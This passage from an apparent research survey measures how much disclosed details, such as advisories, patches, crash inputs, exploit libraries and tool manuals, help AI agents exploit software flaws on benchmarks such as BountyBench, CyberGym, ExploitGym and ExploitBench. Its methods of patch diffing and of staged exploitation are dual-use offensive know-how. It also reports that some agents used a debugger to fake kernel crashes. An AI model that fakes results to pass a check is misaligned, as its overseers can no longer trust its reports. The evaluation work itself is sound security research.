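The average rose from about 4% to 47%. The agent that did best without information gained only 35 percentage points, so being better at finding flaws did not mean being better at using a report. Refusals may partly explain this. Codex CLI refused 14% of the time with o3 and 11% with o4-mini, while most other agents never refused.

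Unlike Detect, Exploit gives the agent not only the report but also a verifier, which is a script that checks for a particular result, and any other details the attack requires. One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, lets a user delete projects that belong to someone else. One agent succeeded with only the weakness type and the report's title, which described the problem. It still had to log in as two users, find a project belonging to one of them, delete it as the other, and confirm that it was gone. In the Exploit task, the agent had the target project's identifier and a script that checked whether the project had disappeared, so a successful attack needed only a login and a delete request.

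The verifier also spares the agent from having to work out what a successful attack looks like. In Detect, the agent must do this itself, because its exploit has to report success on the vulnerable software and failure on the patched version. On PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, one agent that knew the weakness type crashed the application, but its own check did not register the crash. The agent passed only because the benchmark separately monitors whether the software is still available. Some of the agents that failed Detect may have had a working attack but a faulty test for it.

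A verifier also makes it easier to correct mistakes before submitting. The agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tested its attack first in 20 of its 27 successful Exploit runs. In one of them, the full report was valuable even though its steps did not work as written. The agent followed them, found that its account lacked the necessary permission, and then overloaded the server a different way, without creating any new records.

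The two middle levels come closer to isolating the effect of the information, because the task and the answer format are the same as in Detect. Zhang and colleagues valued each agent's finds by adding up the bounties paid for them. The eight agents' finds totaled $9,700 with no information and $18,705 with the weakness type. Six agents improved and two did worse. Codex CLI with o4-mini fell from $2,400 to $1,475, and the agent running Gemini fell from $1,080 to $125. Individual bounties in the benchmark range from tens of dollars to more than $30,000, so a single find can change these totals substantially.

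When agents were also given the flaw's title, all of them had success rates distinguishable from zero at 95% confidence, compared with only two without it. A title can be a substantial hint. For example, the Lunary flaw's title states that a user can delete any organisation's project, which is most of what an attacker needs to know.

Agents also spent less when given more information. Across all eight agents, attempts cost a total of about $1,175 with no information, $1,048 with the weakness type, $977 with the title, and $384 with the full report and verifier. Part of the saving came from higher success rates, because an agent stopped trying a task once it had succeeded. About three-quarters of the fall came at the last step, which added the report, supporting details and verifier together.

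Besides a description, one title included the CVE number of a flaw in curl, a program for transferring data. Claude Code used the number to fetch curl's own page about the flaw, then went back to the code with a better idea of where to look and succeeded. As with the CVE descriptions in 2024, the measured value of such a title includes whatever the agent can find online with it.

### Knowing where to look

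AgentCyberRange applies the same approach to 2026 models. Its web tasks cover 110 flaws in 15 applications, including WordPress and the image-generation workflow builder ComfyUI. At level 0, the agent gets only the site's address. Level 1 adds the addresses within the site that contain flaws, and level 2 adds the type of flaw at each one.

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks at level 0 and 33.0% at level 2. These figures are averages over three separate attempts, so they are closer to pass@1 than to pass@3. Liu and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the addresses, which raised scores by as much as 21.8 points from level 0 to level 1. Knowing the type of flaw brought smaller and less consistent gains.

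Their analysis of failures supports this. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the front page but only 11% of those six away. Most agents stayed on obvious pages and never reached the vulnerable ones. The team of agents from 2024 had the same difficulty with the hidden address in alf.io, which suggests that finding the vulnerable part of a web application has remained a bottleneck even as models have become much stronger.

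A flaw's type can matter as well as its location. In BountyBench, the type alone nearly doubled the value of what the agents found. The order of the hints may explain part of the difference from AgentCyberRange, because BountyBench gives the type first and AgentCyberRange gives the location first. Suppose an agent exploits 5% of flaws with no hint, 20% with the type, 30% with the location and 35% with both. The type adds 15 percentage points if the agent gets it first, but only five if the agent already has the location.

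Hints overlap like this when an agent can work one out from the other. A single page has a limited number of inputs, so an agent that knows which page is vulnerable can try each common attack on it. An agent that knows only the type of flaw can concentrate on the parts of the site where such flaws usually occur. The value of a hint therefore depends on what the agent already knows, and a benchmark that adds hints in a fixed order measures only one of the possible values.

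Repeated attempts can also make up for missing information. Over three attempts at level 0, GPT-5.5 solved 28.2% of the web tasks at least once, close to the 33.0% it averaged per attempt with both hints. It found 31 flaws, only 17 of them in more than one attempt. For an attacker who can try several times unnoticed, the addresses and types may help less than the 17-point difference suggests.

The network tasks, in which an agent starts from an entry machine and tries to take over others inside a simulated company, follow a different pattern. Level 1 provides a map of the network, but this gave several agents little benefit because they still had to match the information to particular machines and combine several steps into one attack. Level 2 adds CVE numbers, configuration mistakes, or the locations of leaked passwords. GPT-5.5 scored 46.3% at level 2, up from 31.7% at level 0.

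These levels only partly match what the public knows. An outsider could look up a CVE entry but would not normally have a company's network map or know where its passwords had leaked. No public notice exists for 54 of the 110 web flaws, because they are either undisclosed or were added to the software by the researchers. This helps limit how much a model can rely on what it memorized in training, but it also means that a 17-point gain on these tasks is not an estimate of what published advisories would add.

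### Ceilings and unintended solutions

The same kind of hint can help a single model by very different amounts. GPT-4.1 gained about six points from the description in CyberGym and 55 points from the report and verifier in BountyBench. The tasks and harnesses differed, and the BountyBench material included far more than a short description. The size of a gain also depends on how well the agent does without the hint.

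An agent that solves almost nothing may be unable to use a hint, and an agent that already solves almost everything has little room to improve. One way to see this is to suppose that a hint always multiplies the odds of success by six, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

| Success without the hint | Success with the hint | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 13 |
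| 50% | 86% | 36 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

The hint multiplies the odds by six in each row, but the gain in percentage points first grows and then shrinks. The factor of six is illustrative, and real hints do not affect every task equally. Still, the example shows why a small gain for a strong model does not mean that the hint contained little information.

CyberGym scores are now close to this ceiling. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 tests, GPT-5 had the best level-1 score, 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws. In 2026, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 85.3% on a complete level-1 run, so a crash trace or patch could add at most 14.7 points. Measuring how much the description itself contributed would require a level-0 run with the same model and harness.

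More reasoning can raise scores as much as a hint does. GPT-5 scored 7.7% on the same 300 flaws with very little reasoning before acting, and 22.0% with a lot. That 14-point gain is more than twice what the description added for GPT-4.1. If two runs differ in both reasoning and information, the two effects cannot be separated from the scores alone.

Unintended solutions can also distort the measured value of information, in a direction that depends on the grader. CVE-Bench accepts an attack through any flaw that produces one of its eight outcomes. Without descriptions, an agent might exploit two of the intended flaws and get into three other sites through easier ones. With descriptions, it might concentrate on the intended flaws and exploit five of them. It would score five out of 40 in both settings, so the descriptions would appear worthless even though the agent exploited more than twice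 as many of the intended flaws with them.

CyberGym can overstate how much a description helps an agent find flaws in general, because the description also identifies which crash will count. At level 0, the agent may look for any flaw in the code, but it gets credit only if its input crashes the old version and not the patched one. Its prompt says to stop as soon as it causes a crash, and it can test its input only on the old version. An agent that finds a real but different flaw therefore stops with no sign that it has the wrong one, and gets no credit.

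Across all their tests, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that also crashed the patched software. After removing duplicates, they traced some of these crashes to nine previously unknown flaws still present in the latest versions. Others happened because developers had fixed the original flaw incompletely. The benchmark initially counted these cases as failures, even though the agents had found real flaws. The researchers later replaced the incomplete patches with complete ones.

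AgentCyberRange is similarly strict. Its grader first checks that an attack worked, then compares the address the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution. Liu and colleagues say this prevents an agent from getting credit for a different flaw of the same type. The agents also reported valid flaws outside the list of 110, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI that lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder. The 16.1% at level 0 therefore measures only how many listed flaws GPT-5.5 found and leaves out some of what the model could do unaided.

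Even a test that runs an input on both the old and patched versions of a program can count a hit on the wrong flaw as a success. For example, if the patch also blocks a neighbouring flaw, an input aimed at that flaw crashes only the old version. When only hits on the intended flaw count, GLM-5.3's score falls from 85.3% to 78.8%, a difference of about 98 of the 1,507 tasks, or roughly one in 13 of its apparent successes.

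An agent without a description (level 0) cannot know which flaw the benchmark intends, so the stricter count would probably remove a larger share of its successes than of those at level 1, where the agent has the description. The description would then look more valuable under the strict count than under the usual one.

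## Patches and crash inputs as starting points

As with Tutor LMS, a patch usually reveals more about a flaw than the CVE entry does, because it has to change the faulty code. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 16-character name and then copies in a name of any length. The patch adds a line that rejects names of more than 16 characters, which shows both that the length check was missing and that longer names were unsafe.

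Patch diffing means comparing the versions of a program from before and after a fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that it also works on compiled programs, so keeping the source code private does not prevent it. It can also start before users have the fix. For the 18 Firefox flaws in their study, the code change became public a median of 19 days before the release that contained it.

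Patches often contain clues beyond the changed lines. Developers usually write a message explaining the change, and many add a test that reproduces the old flaw so they will notice if it returns. Such a test can provide most of a proof of concept. Xiao and colleagues removed these tests before giving the Firefox patches to AI models.

A patch shows where a developer made the repair, which may not be where the damage occurs. One fix to the Linux kernel's firewall code changed how the kernel handles objects called sets. The agents that worked from this patch assumed that the flaw corrupted a set and kept trying to make that happen, but none of them reproduced the flaw. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch-to-PoC* that the known exploit corrupts a related object that neither the patch nor its message mentions.

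An attacker who starts from a patch can get three different results. Locating the flaw means knowing which code is wrong and under what condition. Triggering it means producing an input that reaches that code and makes the program misbehave, usually by crashing. Gaining control means making the program do what the attacker chooses. In the example above, a very long name might crash the program by overwriting whatever is stored next in memory. To gain control, the attacker would need to know what is stored there and replace it with something useful, on a system that randomises its memory layout to make this hard.

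### From a patch to a crash

Pu and colleagues tested how often an agent given a patch could trigger a crash, using 100 flaws in the Linux kernel. The flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers for kernel exploits, so a person had already exploited each one. For each flaw, the agent received only the code change that fixed it and the developer's commit message. The harness built the kernel from the commit before the fix and ran it in a virtual machine. The agent could read the source code, run test programs and use a debugger, but it could not search the internet.

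The researchers counted any kernel crash as a success, because software cannot easily determine whether two crashes have the same cause. For the stronger model, they also checked by hand that the crashes came from the intended flaw. The researchers counted four cases across the two models as failures because the agent had used the debugger to tamper with the kernel and fake a crash.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, crashed the kernel for 56 of the 100 flaws with one run per flaw. GPT-5.1 Codex, at medium reasoning, did so for 47. Attempts averaged 19 minutes with one configuration and 34 with the other, and cost between $4 and $5. Repeated runs with Codex Max raised its total to 64, and further attempts added nothing.

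The stronger agent rarely failed because it couldn't reach the relevant code. In 29 of its failed runs, it set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line, and the kernel reached at least one of them every time. The agent had more trouble with timing. It reproduced 29% of the flaws that depend on two operations happening at nearly the same moment, compared with 64% of the others.

Pu and colleagues also examined 13 flaws that had public write-ups but that no configuration had reproduced. In eight cases the agent had misunderstood the cause of the flaw, in three the test environment was at fault, and in two the agent could not get the timing right. An agent can therefore locate a flaw from its patch and still misunderstand the cause.

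The developer's message helped agents cause a crash even when they already had the patch. When the researchers withheld the message and left only the code change, the success rates fell from 56% to 39% and from 47% to 36%. Almost all of the loss came from flaws whose messages acknowledged a real problem. For the 13 flaws whose messages did not, removing the text made practically no difference.

Memorized training data probably explains little of this performance. The stronger model reproduced 59% of the flaws fixed before its knowledge cutoff and 52% of those fixed after it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

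### From a crash to control

Xiao and colleagues tested agents without internet access on both steps, from patch to crash and from crash to control. For Firefox, the agents received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and the old and new versions of the browser's JavaScript engine. For Windows, whose source code is private, they received the old and new compiled files, an approximate reconstruction of the old code, a list of differences and Microsoft's advisory. Each model had three attempts at each step.

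| Target and model | Patches | Crashes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Firefox engine, Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Windows kernel, Claude Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Windows kernel, Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |

For Firefox, control meant running code that could read a file the JavaScript engine should not be able to reach. For Windows, it meant giving an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

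The two models produced fairly similar numbers of crashes but very different numbers of working attacks. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model fees, or roughly $120 each, while its eight full attacks cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. Benchmarks that stop at the crash, such as CyberGym, therefore leave out the more expensive part of the work.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym by some of the same researchers, starts where CyberGym stops. Of its 898 tasks, all based on real flaws, 520 involve userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the kernel), 185 involve V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

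In each task, the agent gets the source code, build instructions, the compiled program, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a running copy of the target to attack. The researchers withhold the patch by default. The agent can download Ubuntu and Python packages and the tools for building V8, but a proxy blocks the rest of the internet, partly to stop agents from finding answers through web search.

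To succeed, the agent had to run code with privileges it should not have had and use them to retrieve a secret generated for that run. An AI judge then read the record of the attempt and rejected it if the agent had used a different flaw or copied a known public exploit. Agents had one attempt of up to two hours per task. The developers had switched off their models' usual safety filters, and the main runs did not include standard defences such as randomised memory layouts.

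| Software | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 | 71 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 22 |
| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |

Both models retrieved the secret more often than these figures show, Mythos Preview in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210. In the additional tasks, they exploited a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually they noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Occasionally they decided the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for another.

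Wang and colleagues then reran the successful tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since an agent can fail a task it solved before, but the defences probably caused most of it.

A crash input may provide little help. In one V8 task, the supplied five-line script crashed only a special debugging version of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. GPT-5.4 worked out why the debugging version crashed, wrote a different script that made the normal version read memory it should not, and eventually ran its own code. With the standard defences on, it could no longer do this.

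### The stages of an attack on V8

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far an agent gets in exploiting a flaw, because a pass-or-fail score gives zero both to an agent that almost gains control and to one that never triggers the flaw. It splits exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers, and tests nine models on 41 known V8 flaws.

The agent receives a short description, the patch, the source code with its history, and compiled copies of both the vulnerable and fixed versions. It gets no separate proof of concept, although many patches include a test that triggers the flaw. None of its six tools is a web search, but one runs shell commands. V8's normal defences stay on, including its sandbox, which is meant to confine the damage from a flaw to one region of memory.

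For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each tier in the best of three runs of up to 300 steps.

| Tier | What the agent demonstrates | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Manipulates memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
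| 2 | Learns addresses or manipulates memory outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Redirects the program or runs its own code | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Reaching tier 5 mostly shows that a model can read a patch. The large difference is between tiers 3 and 2, where the agent has to get out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview took 18 flaws to tier 1 and ran its own code on all of them. GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one flaw but ran its own code only in a separate test with OpenAI's Codex harness. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later paper on long exploitation tasks, separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or higher, because so many models stop just below it.

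More time would probably not have helped the weaker models much. Lee and Brumley found that failed runs ended at widely varying points rather than clustering at the 300-step limit. The kind of flaw mattered more. The public models did best on flaws in WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, and worst on flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript while it runs. Those compiler flaws often make V8 produce incorrect code without crashing, so gaining control does not always involve causing a crash first.

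The automatic grading makes it hard to reuse an attack from a write-up, because each submission must work three times with different memory layouts and secrets. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained fixed memory addresses, and none of them earned credit that way. A model can still reuse a general technique it learned in training, as a human expert would.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes at least one attack that improved on the published ones. Mythos Preview's exploit for CVE-2023-6702 worked almost every time, whereas the known public exploits depended on chance. Lee had discussed the same approach with an earlier exploit's author, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

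### The difficulty that remains after disclosure

ExploitGym gives an agent most of what it needs to identify the flaw, so its scores mainly reflect how hard the flaw is to exploit. The scores can't show how much an advisory adds, because there is no run without the supplied information for comparison. Suppose an agent exploits 17% of the flaws when it has the description and the crash input. That information would add 15 percentage points if the agent exploited 2% without it, but only 2 points if it exploited 15%.

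Such a score puts a rough limit on how much an advisory can help. A CVE entry normally contains less than the material in ExploitGym, so it should not raise the same agent's score much above 17% on the same tasks under the same conditions. An advisory that explains how to build the attack could raise it further, and a public exploit certainly could.

Some failures in ExploitGym have causes other than difficulty in building an attack. The benchmark has no reference exploits for many tasks, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Agents solved 239 tasks at least once across all the models and some longer runs, so at least that many are possible. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, and it solved seven tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6.

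Failures in ExploitBench are easier to interpret because the tiers show where they occur. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws but did not escape the sandbox with any of them. Better descriptions of those 24 flaws would probably have helped little, since the agent could already trigger them.

### Results from later in 2026

The remaining difficulty has shrunk quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the model of that name, gives these scores:

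| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

Later ExploitGym scores are hard to compare with the original ones. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the paper, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.5's higher score is presumably due to changes to the harness or the limits. Such changes may also explain part of the rise from 17% in May to 42% in September.

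On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code, and partial credit otherwise. Astra's score of 100% therefore means it ran its own code in all 41 tasks, though not always by using the flaw it had been given. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, the flaw for which Mythos Preview had built its unusually reliable attack. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and exploited that instead. OpenAI warns that knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the score.

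Because of this concern, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, all after Astra's knowledge cutoff (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

The drop from 100% to 39% does not cleanly measure how much training memory helped. The newer flaws may be harder, and the two percentages may measure different things, since OpenAI discusses the new test in terms of how often the model ran its own code. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks on the newer set, so its score there does not depend only on the information supplied.

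## Reference material and exploit libraries

An agent attacking the Tutor LMS site might have reference material that doesn't describe the site's flaw, such as WordPress's documentation on capability checks, a general description of missing-authorisation flaws, the sqlmap manual, or Wordfence's article on the earlier flaw in the plugin. Each of these could help the agent work out an attack. If it had a working exploit for CVE-2024-4223, it would only have to recognise that the exploit applies and run it correctly.

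A large collection of reference material or exploits does not fit in a prompt, so the agent usually searches it and reads only what the search returns. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### From an unfamiliar target to a usable document

The agent first has to identify the product and its version, and a mistake here undermines every later step. Even a correct version number may not show whether the software is vulnerable, since some Linux distributions fix a flaw without changing the number. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this uncertainty into PentestGPT v2, the agent they describe in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* The agent assigns a confidence of only 0.5 when a version matches a known flaw, and raises it to 0.8 when a scanner confirms the flaw and a public exploit exists.

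Next the agent turns its problem into a query. In *CRAKEN* (Shao, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a model condenses the agent's work so far into a task description, a search query and a few keywords. If the agent suspects the wrong kind of flaw, it will get good documents about a problem it doesn't have.

CRAKEN then selects among the results by having a model judge whether the documents are relevant. Only 43.8% pass, even though the model is instructed to be lenient and accept a shared keyword as sufficient.

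Adapting a document to the target is even harder. CRAKEN's model writes a short hint based on the documents, and the system also checks whether the documents support the hint. Hints fail this check 72.7% of the time, and the system then tries again. A hint that passes may still be wrong for the target, because the document may describe another version or a flaw that only looks similar. Agents also copy documents when they should adapt them, as o3 did with the general hacking guides in the Illinois group's tests.

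Finally, the result needs checking. In CRAKEN, a model decides whether the hint answers the query, and 95.2% of the supported hints pass. This test is weak because it happens before the agent has tried the hint on the challenge.

### Write-ups of other challenges

Shao and colleagues tested CRAKEN on 200 capture-the-flag challenges from the CSAW competitions. CRAKEN adds the retrieval process to an existing system, D-CIPHER, in which a planning agent divides the work among agents that carry it out. Retrieval gives each of those agents a hint when it receives a task. The main collection contains 1,298 write-ups of challenges from other competitions. The researchers left out all CSAW write-ups so the agents could not look up solutions to the test challenges.

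| Model | Without retrieval | With write-ups | Change in challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 21.0% | +4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.5% | 18.5% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 11.5% | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.5% | 11.5% | −4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.0% | 2.0% | −2 |

The five models together solved 127 challenges without retrieval and 129 with it, out of 1,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, solving 22% with a version that also searched a graph of connected concepts, but this was only two challenges more than with ordinary retrieval.

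Even the four-challenge gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance. Outside the miscellaneous category, where the two systems scored the same, the agent with write-ups solved nine challenges that the baseline missed, while the baseline solved five that the agent missed. If the write-ups made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time.

The comparison with D-CIPHER does not quite isolate the documents, because CRAKEN also makes extra model calls to write and check the hints. Those calls might help by themselves. A better test keeps the retrieval process and changes the collection, which Shao and colleagues also did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

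| Collection | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 19.0% |
| 1,298 write-ups | 21.0% |
| 4,656 code samples | 17.5% |
| 135 attack payloads | 16.0% |
| All three together | 15.5% |

The agent did slightly worse with the code samples and payloads than with no collection, so the extra model calls probably don't explain the gain from the write-ups. Adding the other two collections to the write-ups lowered the score by 5.5 points, possibly because less useful documents crowded out better ones. However, these are single scores that differ by at most 11 challenges, so the order of the collections is uncertain.

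The score fell to 17% when the knowledge went to the planning agent instead of the agents doing the work. Shao and colleagues suggest that planning relies more on what the model already knows, while carrying out a step requires specific details. The model that writes the hints may matter too. When the smaller Claude Haiku did the retrieval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score was 19%, the same as with no retrieval.

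In one challenge, the agent had to recover a message encrypted with a faulty version of the RC4 cipher. The retrieved write-ups described other challenges, including one in which a program using a different cipher, AES, reused the same starting value for every message. The common lesson was that an attacker can recover the text when a cipher repeats its stream of secret numbers. With this help, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent in the comparison to solve the challenge. General material is supposed to help in this way, but one success does not show that the write-ups were necessary.

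### Descriptions of weakness classes

A description of a weakness class covers what many flaws have in common, unlike a write-up of one past attack. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a collection drawn mainly from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of types of software mistake. The entry on broken access control, for example, explains the mistake, lists its variants, shows vulnerable code and describes the possible damage, but has no information about the program under test.

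Co-RedTeam is a team of agents that analyse code, plan an attack, run it and evaluate the outcome. The researchers removed one component at a time and tested the rest on BountyBench, CyberGym and Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. The complete system's scores match those the researchers report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Component removed | Cybench | BountyBench, Exploit | BountyBench, Detect | CyberGym |
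|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Weakness documents | 55.2% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| Memory of earlier work | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Ability to run code | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

This is the most direct test of general security documents among these studies, because the rest of the system stays the same. All four scores fell slightly without the documents. On BountyBench's 40 flaws, the drop was three flaws in the Exploit task and one in Detect. Being able to try an attack and see the result improved scores far more than the documents did.

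The documents may be worth somewhat more than these differences suggest. He and colleagues also loaded a small set of items from security databases and human experts into the agents' memory at the start. Removing the documents left these items in place, so the agents still had some written security knowledge. The models had presumably also learned a good deal about common weaknesses in training.

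The memory result doesn't show the value of general reference material alone, because the memory also stores lessons from earlier tasks in the same benchmark, including commands that worked. Many of CyberGym's flaws come from the same projects, so a lesson from one flaw could easily help with another in the same program. In a separate CyberGym test, He and colleagues fixed the memory at its starting contents. Early results were better than with no memory, but performance soon levelled off. Agents that kept adding lessons continued to improve, even when they started with an empty memory.

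### Tool manuals and lists of what exists

An agent can understand an attack and still fail because it does not know how to use the tool. Metasploit, for instance, is a large collection of ready-made attack programs called modules. An agent must give a module's exact name to use it, so a plausible name that does not exist will fail.

In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found that a system running on GPT-4o named a nonexistent module in 16 of its 53 calls to Metasploit modules. In one example, the model tried to list the user accounts on a server by calling "openssh_user_enum" in the exploit category, but the real module is "ssh_enumusers", in a category for scanners.

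The researchers built an index of 3,253 real modules. When the model gives an invalid module name, a program compares the last part of the name with those in the index and substitutes the closest match. This recovered 10 of the 16 calls. The index lets the agent use attacks it already has, but adds no new techniques.

In a separate test on 78 invented Metasploit module names, ordinary document retrieval found a suitable real module for only four, while matching by spelling succeeded about 52% of the time. A search for documents with a similar meaning can return something relevant without finding the exact name Metasploit needs. Even a valid name can belong to a module for the wrong attack.

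Li and colleagues also tested the effect on whole attacks, making ten attempts on each of seven services on Metasploitable 2, a practice machine that is vulnerable by design. The agent retrieved the target file in 59 of 70 attempts (84%) with the corrector and 50 of 70 (71%) without it. This difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. It also reflects more than the effect of the index, because the corrector fills in missing settings and checks that the parts of an attack are compatible.

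Manuals address a related problem, which is that agents misuse existing tools. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts by five systems and attributed 42% of the failures to gaps in tools or knowledge, such as incorrect commands. They then gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it had lacked. Its score on XBOW, a set of 104 web challenges, rose from 27% to 38%. The 27% matches the score they report for GPT-4o. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of manuals, and the gain of about 11 challenges is larger than any gain from write-ups or weakness descriptions. However, the tests of those materials used different tasks and agents, and Deng and colleagues were fixing gaps they had already found.

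### Working exploits for the target

*Shell or Nothing* (Mai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TermiAgent, a system with a library of working attack code. The researchers searched GitHub for public exploits of flaws that let an attacker run commands on a remote machine. They then used a language model to package the code with the software it needs and a short manual. This produced 1,378 packaged exploits, and they added 1,077 more from Metasploit.

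Each of their test machines has one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. The agent starts with only the machine's address or an address range that includes it. It must find the vulnerable service, choose an exploit and gain control of the machine. The benchmark's 30 flaws all have public exploit code on GitHub, so the library, unlike CRAKEN's write-ups, can contain the exploit the agent needs, though the agent still has to work out which one that is.

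Mai and colleagues removed parts of the system using the model Qwen3-30B, with five attempts on each of 230 machines:

| Configuration | Machines compromised at least once |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 118 (51%) |
| Without the packaged GitHub exploits | 83 (36%) |
| Without the method for selecting relevant memories | 39 (17%) |

The packaged exploits added 35 machines, or 15 percentage points. This comparison isolates the library's effect fairly well, but the agent apparently still had Metasploit without the library, since the researchers describe removing only the packaged code from GitHub. The model could also have remembered some attacks from training. A comparison against an agent with no exploit code at all might show a larger gain.

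The gain may also come from only a few flaws. The 230 machines share 30 flaws, so each flaw appears on an average of about eight machines, alongside different harmless services. Five flaws that the agent could exploit only with the library might account for all 35 machines.

The agent in the bottom row had the whole library but did worse than the agent that kept its memory method and lost the packaged exploits. At every step, the bottom-row agent's model received the complete record of the attack instead of only the parts relevant to the service it was working on, so it may have lost track of where to use the exploits.

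With the library and the memory method in place, larger models had no clear advantage. Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, compromised 137 machines, compared with 128 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 and 91 for GPT-5. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, compromised 67. These results are consistent with the library replacing much of the skill needed to write an attack. However, Mai and colleagues tested only Qwen3-30B without the library, so we don't know how much the other models relied on it.

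### Why exploit code fails to run

Public exploit code is often not ready to use. It may need an old version of a programming language, a missing library or settings that its author never wrote down. Mai and colleagues tried to package 1,825 script-based exploits and succeeded with 64%.

They also tested what happens when part of the packaging information is missing. For each of the 30 flaws in their benchmark, they chose one public exploit at random and checked by hand whether the packaged version worked against the vulnerable software.

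| Information left out | Exploits that worked, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Operating-system packages | 15 |
| Steps of the attack | 11 |
| Command settings | 7 |
| Example of use | 7 |
| Required code libraries | 0 |

Even with all the information, 11 of the 30 exploits failed against the software they were written for. Leaving out the required libraries rarely stopped packaging from finishing, but none of the resulting exploits ran successfully. A test that only checks whether the package builds would therefore miss these failures.

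The documentation mattered almost as much as the code. Omitting an example of how to run the exploit reduced the number of working exploits from 19 to seven. So an agent with an exploit but no instructions may be much less capable than one with both, and "access to a public exploit" can describe either.

### Whether stronger models still need the documents

Deng and colleagues argue that retrieval mostly makes up for weaknesses that disappear as models improve, and that a model that already knows a tool gains little from reading its manual. They cite five systems with different designs, whose scores on XBOW ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o and from 40% to 49%, a narrower spread, with GPT-5.

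This is indirect evidence, because the systems differ in much more than their documents. Deng and colleagues' own agent also complicates the argument, because adding a layer of tools and knowledge raised its XBOW score from 54% to 68% with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5. The layer combines standard interfaces for 38 tools, prepared sequences of actions and a searchable collection of manuals, vulnerability descriptions and general attack guides. The researchers did not test the collection separately, so its share of the 14-point gain is unknown.

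On a simulated company network, the agent took over two of five machines whether or not it had the same layer. Attacks there require a long series of steps, and the agent improved only when the researchers added better planning and memory. General documents seem to help most when a task depends on a fact the agent lacks or a correctly written command.

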